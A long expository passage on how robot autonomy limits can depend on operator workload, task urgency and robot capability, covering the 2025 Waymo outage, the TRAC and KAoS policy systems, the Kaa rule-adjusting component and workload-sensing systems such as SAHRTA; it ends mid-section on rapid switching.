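# Context-sensitive limits on robot autonomy: how operator workload, task urgency and robot capability decide what a robot may do alone

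## What an autonomy limit is and what it can depend on

An autonomy limit is a rule that says which actions a robot may take alone, which need a person's approval first and which it may not take at all. Nearly all autonomous machines need such rules. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* that the vast majority of those under development can work by themselves only under certain conditions and may need human help outside them. The operator is the person who gives that help, often to several robots at once. A limit can stay the same for as long as the robot is in service, or it can change with the circumstances. The circumstances that matter most are how busy the operator is, how urgent the task is and whether the robot can do it.

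At an industrial site, one operator might oversee 20 inspection robots that drive between pumps and tanks, read gauges, photograph joints and sample the air. In an aisle behind a tank, one robot comes across an object it cannot identify, most likely a coil of hose or a fallen tarpaulin. It can go around the object, wait, turn back, or send the operator a picture and ask.

On a routine round, when the operator is free, the robot should ask, because the answer takes half a minute and the gauge will read the same afterwards. If the operator is steering another robot down a blocked stairway and has four more requests in the queue, asking would take attention away from a task that needs it more. The robot would then do better to skip the gauge, continue its round and record what it encountered.

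The answer is different during a gas leak. If this robot is the nearest one with a gas detector, waiting delays finding the source of the leak. With clear floor on either side, it should go around the object without asking. It should also report the object at once and insistently, because the object could be a worker who has collapsed.

If the camera is dirty, the dirt may be why the robot failed to recognise the object, in which case its estimate of the clear floor is unreliable too. The robot should then stop and ask the operator, or leave the job to another robot, even during the leak. If the operator is busy, the leak is real and the camera is dirty all at the same time, no rule gives a good outcome, and the designer can only choose in advance which bad outcome to accept.

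### Able and permitted

In an early review of the field, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues separated two dimensions of autonomy, what a robot is capable of doing and what it has permission to do (summarised in Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, 2024). A robot can have either without the other. The robot in the aisle is able to pass the object if its sensors, planner and wheels will get it through without a collision, and it has permission to pass if a rule lets it try without asking.

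If an autonomy limit is too strict for the robot's abilities, the robot keeps asking questions it could have settled itself, which takes the operator's time and delays the task. If the limit is too loose, the robot will sooner or later hit something. The people who set the limit can see needless questions on every shift, though each one does little harm, whereas a robot acting beyond its competence may show no sign of trouble for months and then cause an accident.

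In Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme, a person can adjust what a robot is permitted to do, what it must do, what it is able to do, and what others think it could plausibly do. At the site, the operator might permit the robots to pass unidentified objects, oblige them to report every blocked aisle, or send someone to wipe a lens, which changes a robot's ability but not the rules. Expectations shift too, since an operator who has watched a robot squeeze past pallets all week will expect it to manage the next one. Designers can write permissions and obligations as explicit rules in systems such as KAoS and TRAC, but they have to estimate ability, which can change while the written rules stay the same.

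### Four levels of autonomy

Permission comes in degrees. Basich and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy by the kind of human involvement that each one requires:

1. The human acts. The operator drives the robot past the object by remote control, or walks over and moves the object. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) counts remote driving and doing the job by hand alike as this level.
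2. The human approves first. The robot sends a picture and its intended path, and stays where it is until the operator agrees.
3. The human watches and can override. With the rescue and inspection robots in *Hector UI* (2025), the operator sees the planned path and the task list and can pause or stop the mission at any time.
4. No human takes part. The robot drives down a clear corridor at night and nobody follows it on a screen.

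Approval and override differ in what the robot does when the operator says nothing. A robot that needs approval stands still, so a busy operator stops its work. A robot under supervision carries on, which means that nobody is supervising it when the operator is busy, even though the level is still called supervised and depends on someone being available to step in.

An autonomy level applies to an action in a particular situation, and one mission often mixes several levels. The robot in *Hector UI* searches a building under supervision, but its software can also stop to ask the operator to confirm a possible victim. The formal model behind the four levels gives each pair of situation and action its own set of allowed levels. Older scales have more levels. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten, as does a later one that Beer and colleagues developed for robots. Critics of all such scales,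 including Bradshaw, object that a higher level does not necessarily leave people with less to do. It often gives the operator new and demanding work, so a designer who expects a higher level to reduce staffing should check that it does.

### Why a fixed limit fails

Suppose the site sets one tight limit that requires every robot to ask the operator about every unidentified object. If each of the 20 robots asks three times an hour and each answer takes a minute, the operator spends the entire hour answering. Even then, the operator can keep up only if the questions arrive evenly, and they often have a common cause. For example, steam from a burst pipe that blinds one camera will also blind those nearby, so the requests will arrive together while the operator has to deal with the pipe.

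On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 30% of the city, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the existing congestion.

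*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which may overstate the number of vehicles, since one car can stop more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

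Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves. His reading is compatible with Waymo's. A limit that makes cars ask for help works only as well as the company's arrangements for answering them, so the company has to match the two. Outsiders can't easily judge how badly they were mismatched, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for the size of its fleet.

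Waymo's remedy included changing the limit so that the confirmation check depends on context. The company can now notify its cars of a regional power outage, and a car that reaches a dark traffic signal then does not need to contact remote assistance. The drawback is that the cars now act without a human check at crossings where the designers once wanted one.

A limit that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too tight, because no queue of requests builds up to reveal the problem. Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that may at first drive fully autonomously only on highways, by day and in clear weather. Testing can supply such a starting point, but developers can't determine a system's exact competence at design time if they don't fully know its environment. Even developers who try to be cautious can overestimate the system's competence from early tests. At the inspection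 site, the engineers might have tested the robots in a dry summer with clean cameras and reasonably let them pass unidentified objects alone. If mud gets on the lenses in November, the robots will be worse at this, but the rule will still let them do it alone.

A moderate fixed limit doesn't help much. It is still too tight during a leak and too loose when the lens is dirty, because it stays the same in both situations.

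Fixed limits still have the advantage of being predictable. An operator who knows exactly when a robot will ask for input can plan around it. Reinmund and colleagues warn that when limits change during the work, the robot's behaviour becomes harder to foresee and the operator may not be ready to take back control. *Teaming with Technology*, a synthesis of studies of automation that adapts to its user, reports that such automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety, but that opaque or badly timed switching can erode trust. These findings support changing the limits, provided the operator can see the change and quickly reverse it.

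### Who changes the limit, and on what grounds

The idea of shifting work between people and machines from moment to moment is older than robot teams. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers used the list to divide tasks permanently between them. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, several of whom took part in the later work, recount that researchers in the 1980s proposed changing the division with the demands of the moment, and that a US Navy programme on aircraft cockpits paid for experiments. Roboticists took up the idea in the late 1990s for space missions and urban search and rescue. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) uses the vocabulary of the cockpit research in its title.

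Researchers use inconsistent terms for autonomy that can change. Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 30 define the idea, and they use six different terms for it. Some authors use "adjustable autonomy" to mean that the operator changes the level of autonomy, while Basich and colleagues use it for a system that changes its own level. The chairs of a 1999 symposium on the subject allowed for both, and *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats adjustable autonomy and adaptive automation as the same thing.

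The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes adaptable from adaptive automation. Automation is adaptable if the human can change its level during operation, and adaptive if it changes the level automatically, based on time, the human's performance or state, or some other predefined condition. Adjustable autonomy, in the broad sense of the 1999 symposium, covers both, because the robot's limits change during operation no matter who makes the change. Variable autonomy means nearly the same thing. Reinmund and colleagues define it as a way for people and robots to work together in which the robot moves between levels of autonomy during the job in response to changed circumstances.

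Adaptable and adaptive systems differ in who changes the autonomy limit. *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of unlike robots, is adaptable because the operator can adjust the autonomy of a single robot or the whole team, though the designers have the robots work at the highest feasible level. At the inspection site, an adaptable system would give the operator a switch that lets all 20 robots pass obstacles without asking during a leak, but the operator would have to remember to press it while dealing with the leak. An adaptive system would loosen the limit by itself when the alarm sounded or the queue grew too long. This would spare the operator a task, but it would also mean that a machine had widened its own permissions. Some systems, which researchers call mixed initiative, let either the operator or the machine start the change.

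*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) names context, workload, mission phase and the robot's condition as grounds for an autonomy limit. In their review, Reinmund and colleagues sort the triggers for changing a robot's autonomy into task, operator, system and environment. One system moved from manual to autonomous control as the number of vehicles per operator rose. Another estimated the operator's stress from eye trackers and wristbands, and others responded when the robot's performance fell below a threshold or when the weather worsened. The robot's own state and its surroundings both affect whether it can do the job here and now. The task triggers in the review concern progress, the likelihood of failure, difficulty and sensitivity, but none measures urgency, meaning how fast a task loses its value while the robot waits. These are mostly laboratory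 results, since half of the 28 experiments took place in virtual environments and many of the others on indoor obstacle courses.

People seem to vary autonomy in a similar way when they can choose it themselves. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants played household robots and chose how independently to work. They mostly chose full autonomy for putting toys in a container or vacuuming dust, and some switched to semi-autonomy when a task needed more thought or physical skill. Role-play shows people's intuitions about when to ask, but real robots may be much worse than people at noticing that a task has become hard for them.

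An autonomy limit can vary and still be planned in advance. Small and colleagues, whose work is in the same review, assign a level to each segment of a task before it begins, and the robot switches levels between segments. They argue that this lightens the operator's mental load and lets designers state in advance where automation will act, which helps with legal and ethical requirements. The scheme is rigid because it can only follow changes the designers planned. A designer can make it more flexible by specifying the conditions for a change but not when it will happen. For example, a rule could let a robot go around an unidentified object, and require it to report the object at once, whenever the leak alarm is on and the camera has passed its self-test.

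## Writing limits and notification duties as rules

A person can easily follow a rule about passing unidentified objects during a leak, but before software can enforce it, someone has to define what counts as going around an object, which signal shows that the alarm is on, and what happens if another rule forbids the same move. In the early 2000s, two American research groups built systems for writing such rules: TRAC at SRI International in California, and KAoS at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida.

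### Permission, consultation and context

Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, describe TRAC, a framework in which one person directs a team of software agents, some of which control vehicles. An agent makes three kinds of decision: whether to respond to a new goal or event, which of several plans to use, and how to fill in the plan's details, such as a destination. Its autonomy is the extent to which it may make these decisions on its own.

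The operator can restrict that autonomy in two ways. A permission requirement means the agent must get approval before a given action, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. A consultation requirement leaves a given choice to the operator, such as where to set up a staging base. Consultation probably takes more effort from the operator, who has to come up with an answer rather than just approve or reject the agent's proposal.

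Every rule also has an agent context, which specifies when the rule applies. The context has up to three parts, whose names come from a common way of programming agents. "Beliefs" are what the software currently records about the world, "desires" are the goals or events behind the action, and "intentions" are the activities already under way. One of Myers and Morley's rules requires an agent to get approval before abandoning a survey that the operations manager requested. The context limits this rule to goals that came from that manager, so an agent can drop a survey for somebody else without asking. Another rule requires consultation about staging bases, but only while the agent is in radio contact. Without that condition, a truck out of range would have to consult someone it could not reach.

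In TRAC, designers tag their plans with features, such as "Abandon" or "Survey", and label the items in a plan with roles, such as "Start" and "Destination". Rule writers therefore don't have to name every plan a rule covers. For example, a rule can cover every plan tagged "Abandon" whose current task is a survey, including plans that designers add later.

The software ranks the plans that fit the situation, picks the best one, and checks just before acting whether that plan requires permission. If it does, the software asks the operator. If the operator refuses, the software moves to the next plan, and continues until it finds a permissible one or runs out. The procedure has no step for an operator who doesn't answer, which is the usual problem when the operator is busy.

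TRAC is also permissive, so an agent may do anything that no rule restricts. It assumes that the agents could do the entire job alone and that the operator's rules only tailor how they do it. That assumption fails for a robot with a dirty camera, so a designer who uses this kind of rule on real machines has to include the robot's competence in the context, for instance as a recorded belief that the camera has passed its self-test.

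### When a rule demands a response and every vehicle is busy

Myers and Morley tried their ideas in TIGER, a simulation of relief work after a major hurricane in Central America. A human commander oversees trucks and helicopters that survey roads and bridges, assess what towns need, and help in emergencies. Each task has a type, a location, a deadline and a priority from 0 to 10, and each vehicle works on one task at a time. Emergencies have a severity on the same scale. Under one rule, a vehicle must respond to a medical emergency involving more than ten people if the emergency's severity exceeds the priority of the vehicle's current task. The rule accounts for how much each task matters but ignores the deadline, and therefore urgency.

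Suppose the commander has told the vehicles to take on every medical emergency involving more than five people, and one occurs when all of them are in use. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, point out that software reading the rule literally has no option, because it has no free vehicle to send and the rule forbids ignoring the emergency. Yet the commander clearly expected some vehicle to drop a less important job.

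Their solution lets the software build options it would otherwise have discarded. It combines the plan for responding with a second plan that frees the vehicle by pausing or ending its current task. TIGER considers such a combination only if the current task is not nearly complete, the new task has at least as high a priority, and at least one of the commander's rules recommends the response. The software must also leave the old task in a sensible state. For example, a truck that has already picked up supplies should at least take them to a local depot, so that another vehicle can deliver them. Myers and Morley wrote these clean-up steps by hand, which was practical because each task had fewer than five subtasks and no task depended on another.

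If rules recommend different plans, the software scores each plan p by the priorities of the rules it satisfies and violates:

score(p) = sum of priorities of rules satisfied − sum of priorities of rules violated

Responding to an emergency might satisfy a rule of priority 8 but violate two rules of priorities 5 and 4, while continuing the survey does the reverse. Responding then scores 8 − 9 = −1 and continuing scores 9 − 8 = +1, so the two lower-priority rules together outweigh the higher-priority one. A designer who wants a limit to always hold should therefore enforce it separately from the sum.

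Permission requirements don't conflict in this way, because each one can only add an occasion for asking. They can, however, accumulate until the operator has to approve nearly everything. The conflicts come from rules that recommend what to do. Myers and Morley considered referring each conflict to the operator, but warn that in some domains this would burden the operator with many decisions. They prefer a policy that settles the foreseeable cases and leaves only the rest to a person.

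### Authorizations and obligations in KAoS

KAoS covers more kinds of rule than TRAC. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish four:

- A positive authorization allows an action.
- A negative authorization forbids it.
- A positive obligation requires an action, usually after some trigger.
- A negative obligation waives such a requirement.

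A negative obligation releases the robot from a duty but does not forbid anything. For example, it can waive the warning a robot must sound before moving when the building is empty at night. A permission requirement corresponds to a negative authorization that applies until the operator approves.

A rule system also needs a default for actions that no rule covers. TRAC lets the agent go ahead, whereas KAoS lets the administrator choose between a permissive default, which allows whatever no rule forbids, and a restrictive one, which forbids whatever no rule allows. A permissive default has the drawbacks of a loose limit. A restrictive default seems right for a plant full of flammable gas, but it has the drawbacks of a tight limit in every harmless situation that the rule-writers didn't foresee.

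KAoS rules use a formal vocabulary, written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), that records which things belong to which classes. An operator can require all robots to warn before moving, whereas a programmer who adds a line to one robot's code makes only that robot beep. The KAoS rule also covers any robot that joins the team later, and each robot can beep or flash its lights, depending on what it is able to do.

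The same vocabulary allows the software to find conflicts before they cause trouble. Two rules may conflict if they cover overlapping actions and one forbids what the other allows or requires, or waives what the other requires. In the 2004 version, the rule with the higher priority number took precedence, and a more recent update also counted in a rule's favour. If this didn't resolve the conflict, the administrator could remove a rule, change its priority or have the software "harmonize" the two by narrowing one until they no longer overlapped. Jung and colleagues were still developing a fourth option, which splits a rule so that the overlapping part can have its own priority.

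Checks of this kind miss rules that don't contradict each other but together leave the robot with nothing useful to do. Jung and colleagues give the example of one rule that bans messages within a group and another that bans messages to anyone outside it. Together, they prevent the group from sending any messages. The same problem could easily arise at the inspection site if the rules required robots to ask before they pass an object but also forbade them to send requests while the operator is driving another robot by remote control.

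### Enforcement outside the robot's code

*A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2006) describes how KAoS enforces such rules on real robots. Each robot platform has a component called a guard, which keeps a local copy of the rules. When a command arrives through the KAoS interface, the software translates it into the vocabulary of the rules, checks it against those in force and passes it on or blocks it. A check takes roughly ten milliseconds. Commands that no current rule covers pass through without noticeable delay.

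Because the guard is separate from the robot's own program, the operator doesn't have to trust every manufacturer to build in the right limits. The same rule can apply to robots of different makes, and the operator can read and change it without touching the robots' code. If one robot performs worse than the rest, the operator can tighten the limits for that robot alone.

Johnson and colleagues cite an accident in which an uncrewed aircraft followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed limits for taxiing, but the aircraft did not have this information. An outside check on speed would have added protection, even though the aircraft was following its software exactly.

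An outside guard can screen only the actions that pass through its interface and that somebody has described in the rule vocabulary. It also depends on the information it receives, so if a self-test wrongly passes a dirty camera, the guard will apply the wrong rule. Johnson and colleagues recommend against using these rules for low-level control with tight time constraints, such as balancing, although a rule can set the distance that a robot's obstacle-avoidance system keeps. A guard is also better at preventing actions than at producing them. It can stop a robot with a broken beeper from moving without a warning, but it can't make the beeper sound.

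### Duties to report

A notification rule needs to specify what to report, when, and in how much detail. TIGER's vehicles report task results, problems with tasks, and conditions of general interest such as damage or emergencies. Myers and Morley let the operator set the timing and level of detail of these reports, and expect both to change during a mission. Detailed periodic reports help at the start, when the operator is still learning the situation. In a crisis, the operator may want immediate reports on a few activities and only summaries of everything else.

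In KAoS, a notification rule is an obligation with a trigger. Johnson and colleagues demonstrated this for NASA with a simulated Mars excursion, in which an astronaut asked one of two nearby robots to take his picture. The robot had to come closer first, but a rule arising from an earlier task forbade it to move, so the request failed. The failure triggered obligations to notify the astronaut and, once he agreed, to try to pass the job to another robot that could do it. The second robot took over and beeped before moving, as another rule required. The robots' own programs only had to cover moving, beeping and taking pictures, because the rules supplied the rest of the behavior.

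The recipient of a report can depend on who is doing a particular job at the time. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, give the example of a duty to notify the supply clerk when someone uses the last item in stock. The software looks up who the clerk is when the event occurs, so the rule still works after a change of shift. They also recommend that some problems go only to the team leader, although the whole team typically hears about a problem. At a site with 20 robots, a rule that sent everything to everyone would quickly fill the operator's queue.

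### How Kaa changes a rule

Rules that designers write in advance will sometimes suit the situation badly. For example, if a robot must beep before it moves and its beeper fails, it has to stay where it is unless the rule changes. Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy) is a software component that makes the system adaptive by changing KAoS rules while the robots are working.

Kaa would deal with the failure in four steps:

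1. Something triggers it, in this case the report that the beeper has failed.
2. It compares the options by expected utility. The robot could flash its lights, have another robot give the warning, move without a warning or stay put.
3. It puts the best option into force as a temporary change to the rules.
4. When the beeper works again, it reinstates the original duty.

A companion component called Kab helps find the options. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a robot has a duty to detect motion and its camera fails. Kab could suggest using sonar or giving the duty to another robot, and Kaa would weigh these suggestions against suspending the duty.

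The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given option) × value(outcome)

Kaa calculates this from an influence diagram, a graph that links decisions, uncertain events and the values of the results. In an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that a person is in the robot's way, meeting a person without a warning means a loss of 500 units, and people notice flashing lights three times out of four. Flashing the lights and moving then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.25 × 500 = 2.5 units, and moving without a warning has an expected loss of 0.02 × 500 = 10. If the delay from staying put means a loss of 6 units, flashing the lights and moving has the lowest expected loss, so the robot should do that.

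If the lights are broken as well, the robot should stay where it is, because 6 is less than 10. But during a gas leak the delay might be rated at 40 units instead of 6, and by the same calculation the robot would go out with no warning. Whether that is acceptable depends on numbers that somebody had to choose, including the penalty for hitting a person. So the people running a site will want some limits that Kaa cannot change, whatever the result of the calculation.

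Johnson and colleagues demonstrated Kaa in a project on security robots for transportation. An operator had closed an area to the robots, and a fire then broke out inside it. Kaa detected the emergency and overrode the closure by authorising a one-time exception for robots that could help. In the same project, Kaa changed the set of authorised actions as the US government's threat level moved from green to yellow to red, but there it only selected among sets of rules that people had already written.

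### Who decides first, Kaa or the operator

In one of the group's naval projects, one person managed four robots that were looking for a clear lane ahead of an amphibious landing. A robot that found an object and could not classify it well enough had to get help. In the demonstration of Kaa for mine clearing, the robot sent its query about an uncertain object to the operator, and if the operator did not answer before a timeout, the query went to Kaa. This kept the robot from waiting indefinitely for an answer, as it could under TRAC's procedure.

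That is one of four orders of intervention that a rule-writer can choose:

1. Only the operator decides. This keeps a person in charge of every exception, but the robot waits for as long as the operator is busy.
2. Only Kaa decides. The operator gets no extra requests, and may learn of the change only if a notification rule requires a report.
3. The operator decides first, and Kaa takes over if no answer arrives in time. The mine-clearing demonstration used this order.
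4. Kaa decides first, and the operator gets the cases that Kaa can't settle.

Under the third order, more requests will time out when the operator is busier, so Kaa will make the most decisions when the operator has the least time to check them. A site could reasonably use this order for a skipped gauge reading and still require the first order for anything that might be a person on the floor.

### What the demonstrations established

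In the largest of these demonstrations, two people and five robots of different kinds had to find and apprehend an intruder on a cluttered Navy pier. During the exercise, the commander divided them into two subteams, appointed leaders and later rearranged the teams. People could steer a robot directly or let it search by itself. Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues list two-way spoken dialogue, on-screen gestures and support for robots of widely varying capabilities among their requirements in *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*.

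Some of the rules on the pier required team members to acknowledge requests and respect the chain of command, while others controlled the robots' movements or the use of the wireless network. For example, a person driving a robot remotely could get video at a higher frame rate than someone who was only watching. If a robot drove out of range, the network software could require another robot to move to restore the connection, provided the rules authorised that robot to serve as a relay. In the earlier landing project, a similar move had needed the supervisor's approval, because an unexplained change in a robot's behaviour might alarm the supervisor or harm the mission.

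These demonstrations show that one set of rules can govern different robots outdoors, and that people can change the rules during a mission. In the landing project, for instance, the robots drove around a restricted area that came into force only after they set out. But the papers on KAoS give no figures on whether the rules shortened the search, prevented errors or reduced the operator's workload, and they don't compare a team that had Kaa with one that didn't. In 2006, Johnson and colleagues said their next step was to measure the benefits quantitatively. Their account of the pier exercise two years later mentions the "valuable experience" it provided but again includes no such measurements. TIGER's vehicles were simulated, and Myers and Morley likewise report no trials with operators.

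### Four rules for the inspection site

A rule can depend on workload, task priority and sensor health if software supplies a value for each. The inspection site might begin with the four rules below, which use the number of waiting requests as a rough measure of the operator's workload. "Rank" is the number that decides which rule applies when rules conflict. KAoS calls this number priority, but it is separate from the priority of the robot's task.

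| Rule | Type | Action | When it applies | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative authorization | Pass an unidentified object without approval | Always | 1 |
| 2 | Positive authorization | Pass an unidentified object without approval | Task priority is 8 or higher, more than three requests are waiting, and the floor is clear on one side | 5 |
| 3 | Negative authorization | Pass an unidentified object without approval | The camera has failed its self-test | 5 |
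| 4 | Positive obligation | Report the object to the operator | Always; at once and with an alarm tone if task priority is 8 or higher, otherwise in the log of the round | 5 |

On a routine round only rules 1 and 4 apply, so the robot asks before it passes the object and records it in the log. During a leak, the search for the source might have priority 9, and five requests might be waiting. Rule 2 then applies and outranks rule 1, so the robot goes around the object and sounds the alarm tone on the operator's screen.

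If the camera has failed its self-test during the same leak, rule 2 allows the robot to pass and rule 3 forbids it, and both have rank 5. Suppose the software breaks the tie in favour of the newer rule. If the engineers added rule 3 in November, after mud had caused trouble, rule 3 applies and the robot stops. But if somebody adjusts the number of waiting requests in rule 2 in January, rule 2 becomes the newer one, and robots with dirty cameras start to pass unidentified objects on their own, even though nobody at the site decided to allow it.

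The engineers could raise rule 3 to rank 9, or they could harmonize the two rules by making rule 2 apply only if the camera has passed its self-test. Harmonizing is better here, because anyone who reads rule 2 will see the condition, and the dates no longer matter. If the site had a dozen permissions that relied on the camera, though, a single high-ranking prohibition would be easier to maintain.

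Either way, the robot with the dirty camera stops, and its request for approval is sixth in the queue. The rules no longer conflict, but gas is still escaping. The engineers could add a duty to offer the task to another robot with a clean camera and a gas detector, much as the second robot took over the astronaut's picture. If no such robot is free, the outcome depends on whether the engineers let Kaa decide after a timeout or left the decision to the operator alone.

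## Measuring the operator's workload and acting on it

At the inspection site, rule 2 relaxes a limit once more than three requests are waiting. Software can count requests exactly, but the count measures only the demand on the operator. Workload is that demand relative to what the operator can handle at the moment. Four blurred photographs might take a rested operator one minute and a tired operator five. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, researchers commonly shift work between human and machine when workload is too high or too low, but acknowledge that this idea is hard to make concrete. They have tried questionnaires, task counts, task performance and bodily signals.

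### Four kinds of estimate

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the answers combine into a score from 0 to 100. They usually fill it in after the work, which is too late to help them, and a single score for a long session doesn't show the peaks. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, tested a system that adapts to workload in 52.5-minute trials. NASA-TLX scores at the end were almost the same with the system (60.2) as without it (60.0). But participants also gave short ratings every seven and a half minutes, and in the overloaded periods these averaged 15.2 with the system and 18.7 without it, on a scale from 6 to 30. Asking during the work catches more than asking afterwards, but each question adds to the operator's workload.

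A count of tasks or waiting requests is immediate and almost error-free, but it doesn't measure how hard each item is. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the technical health of five aircraft each. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine coping with a sixth. The designers then displayed all the data together and marked the suspicious values. A check now took two minutes, even when each operator had ten aircraft. A short queue is also ambiguous, because the operator may be idle or may be working at full capacity to keep it short.

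Designers can also use a critical event, such as the leak alarm, as the trigger. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, point out that somebody has to anticipate the event, and that the trigger does not depend on how well a particular operator is coping.

They measured performance instead, by testing whether operators noticed when an icon on their map moved. After four such changes, which took about two and a half minutes, their software helped anyone who had noticed fewer than half. Four changes are too few to give a precise score. If each change is an independent trial, an operator who notices 60% of changes in the long run will still notice fewer than two of the four about 18% of the time and get help by mistake, while one who notices only 30% will notice at least two about 35% of the time and get no help.

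The score also depends on what else is on the screen. In a preliminary experiment, people noticed 13% of the changes that coincided with a flashing status bar and 35% of the others. Performance can also look fine for a while because the operator is working very hard, so it may not drop until the operator can't keep up the effort. Heard and colleagues consider performance hard to measure directly in some work, such as emergency response.

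Bodily signals can be measured continuously without the operator doing anything extra. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp, of student air traffic controllers. They trained software for each student on three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and it distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 75%. During the test, they averaged the signal over 30 seconds, which should make the estimate more accurate but slows the software's response to a sudden rise in workload. Speech and movement also disturb EEG, so the software has to discard some data. Heart rate is easier to record, but it rises when an operator walks across the room as well as when the work gets harder.

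Eye trackers are much faster. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, built a driving system that reacted when the driver had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds. The tracker sometimes lost the eyes when drivers turned their heads, and the software counted this as looking away. Some drivers glanced back and forth so quickly that the system never reacted. Gaze also doesn't show how much more work an operator can take on, so an overwhelmed operator who stares at the right screen looks attentive.

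### How SAHRTA uses its estimates

SAHRTA, for example, works in a closed loop. It estimates workload, changes the work and then estimates again. Heard and colleagues tested it on a NASA simulation in which participants supervised a remotely piloted aircraft. They had to keep a moving circle on a crosshair, reset lights and gauges, control fuel levels by switching pumps, and retune radios on request. Each task had its own screen, and participants walked between them, as they might in the control room of a power plant.

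Wearable sensors and a microphone measure heart rate, breathing, posture, background noise and several features of speech. Every five seconds, SAHRTA estimates five components of workload (cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech) from the last 30 seconds of these signals and the person's current task. It weights the components equally to get an overall figure, which it classes as underload, normal load or overload. Another model uses the last three estimates to predict how well the person will perform a minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1.

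The separate components of workload matter because different kinds of overload can need different remedies. An operator who is talking on the radio when an alarm sounds has to listen and speak at the same time. Showing the alarm on the screen instead would remove that conflict, but automating a steering task would not.

SAHRTA switches automation on and off by these conditions:

- **On:** predicted performance falls below 0.70, or the last three estimates all indicate overload. Every task that the person is not working on becomes automatic.
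- **Off:** predicted performance rises above 0.85, or the last three estimates all indicate underload. All tasks go back to the person.

The system can also change how it communicates. If the person is speaking or the room is noisy, it waits five seconds before playing a sound. If the speech or noise continues, it uses only the screen. It sometimes lets the person retune a radio by voice, so they don't have to walk to the radio screen.

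Heard and colleagues argue that a system can use a continuous estimate to decide how much to change, not only whether to change something. This version makes little use of that advantage because it reduces the estimates to a yes-or-no decision about switching all the neglected tasks together.

Eighteen people took part in the pilot study. Ten worked without SAHRTA. The other eight spent half of the trial with the full system and half with a version that could only automate tasks or only change the interaction. The table gives their average performance, where 1 is best.

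| What SAHRTA could change | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Automation only | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Interaction only | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The score is an average over the tasks that were active, and these differed between conditions, so only the first and third rows compare people doing the same tasks. Changing the interaction alone was associated with better performance at every level of load. But the system detected only that participants were speaking and assumed they had named the right radio and frequency, though they believed it recognised their speech. A real speech recogniser would make mistakes, so the simulation made this change look better than it would in practice. The combination did worse in overload than either change by itself, but this may well be chance, because only four people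 tried each partial version.

In the overloaded periods, SAHRTA's estimate of workload fell from 44 to 40 on a scale that runs to 62. This is weak evidence by itself, because the algorithm that controlled the help also measured its effect, but participants' ratings during the trial also suggest that workload fell. In the underloaded periods, the estimate barely rose, from 9.8 to 10.6. SAHRTA could give back only the tracking task, since it can't create gauge faults to keep someone busy. A system at an inspection site has the same problem on a quiet night, when there is little work to give the operator.

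For a designer of autonomy limits, the interaction changes are more attractive than the automation because they seem to have reduced operators' workload about as much without giving the software any new permission to act.

### Overshoot and rapid switching

Suppose all 20 robots at the inspection site stopped asking questions whenever a single overload flag was up. An operator with six requests in the queue and a robot stuck on the stairs would get relief at once, but would have nothing left to do once the robot was off the stairs. People tend to perform worse with too little work as well as with too much, so the operator might then miss something on the screen. When the flag went down, all 20 robots would start asking again and overload the operator again.

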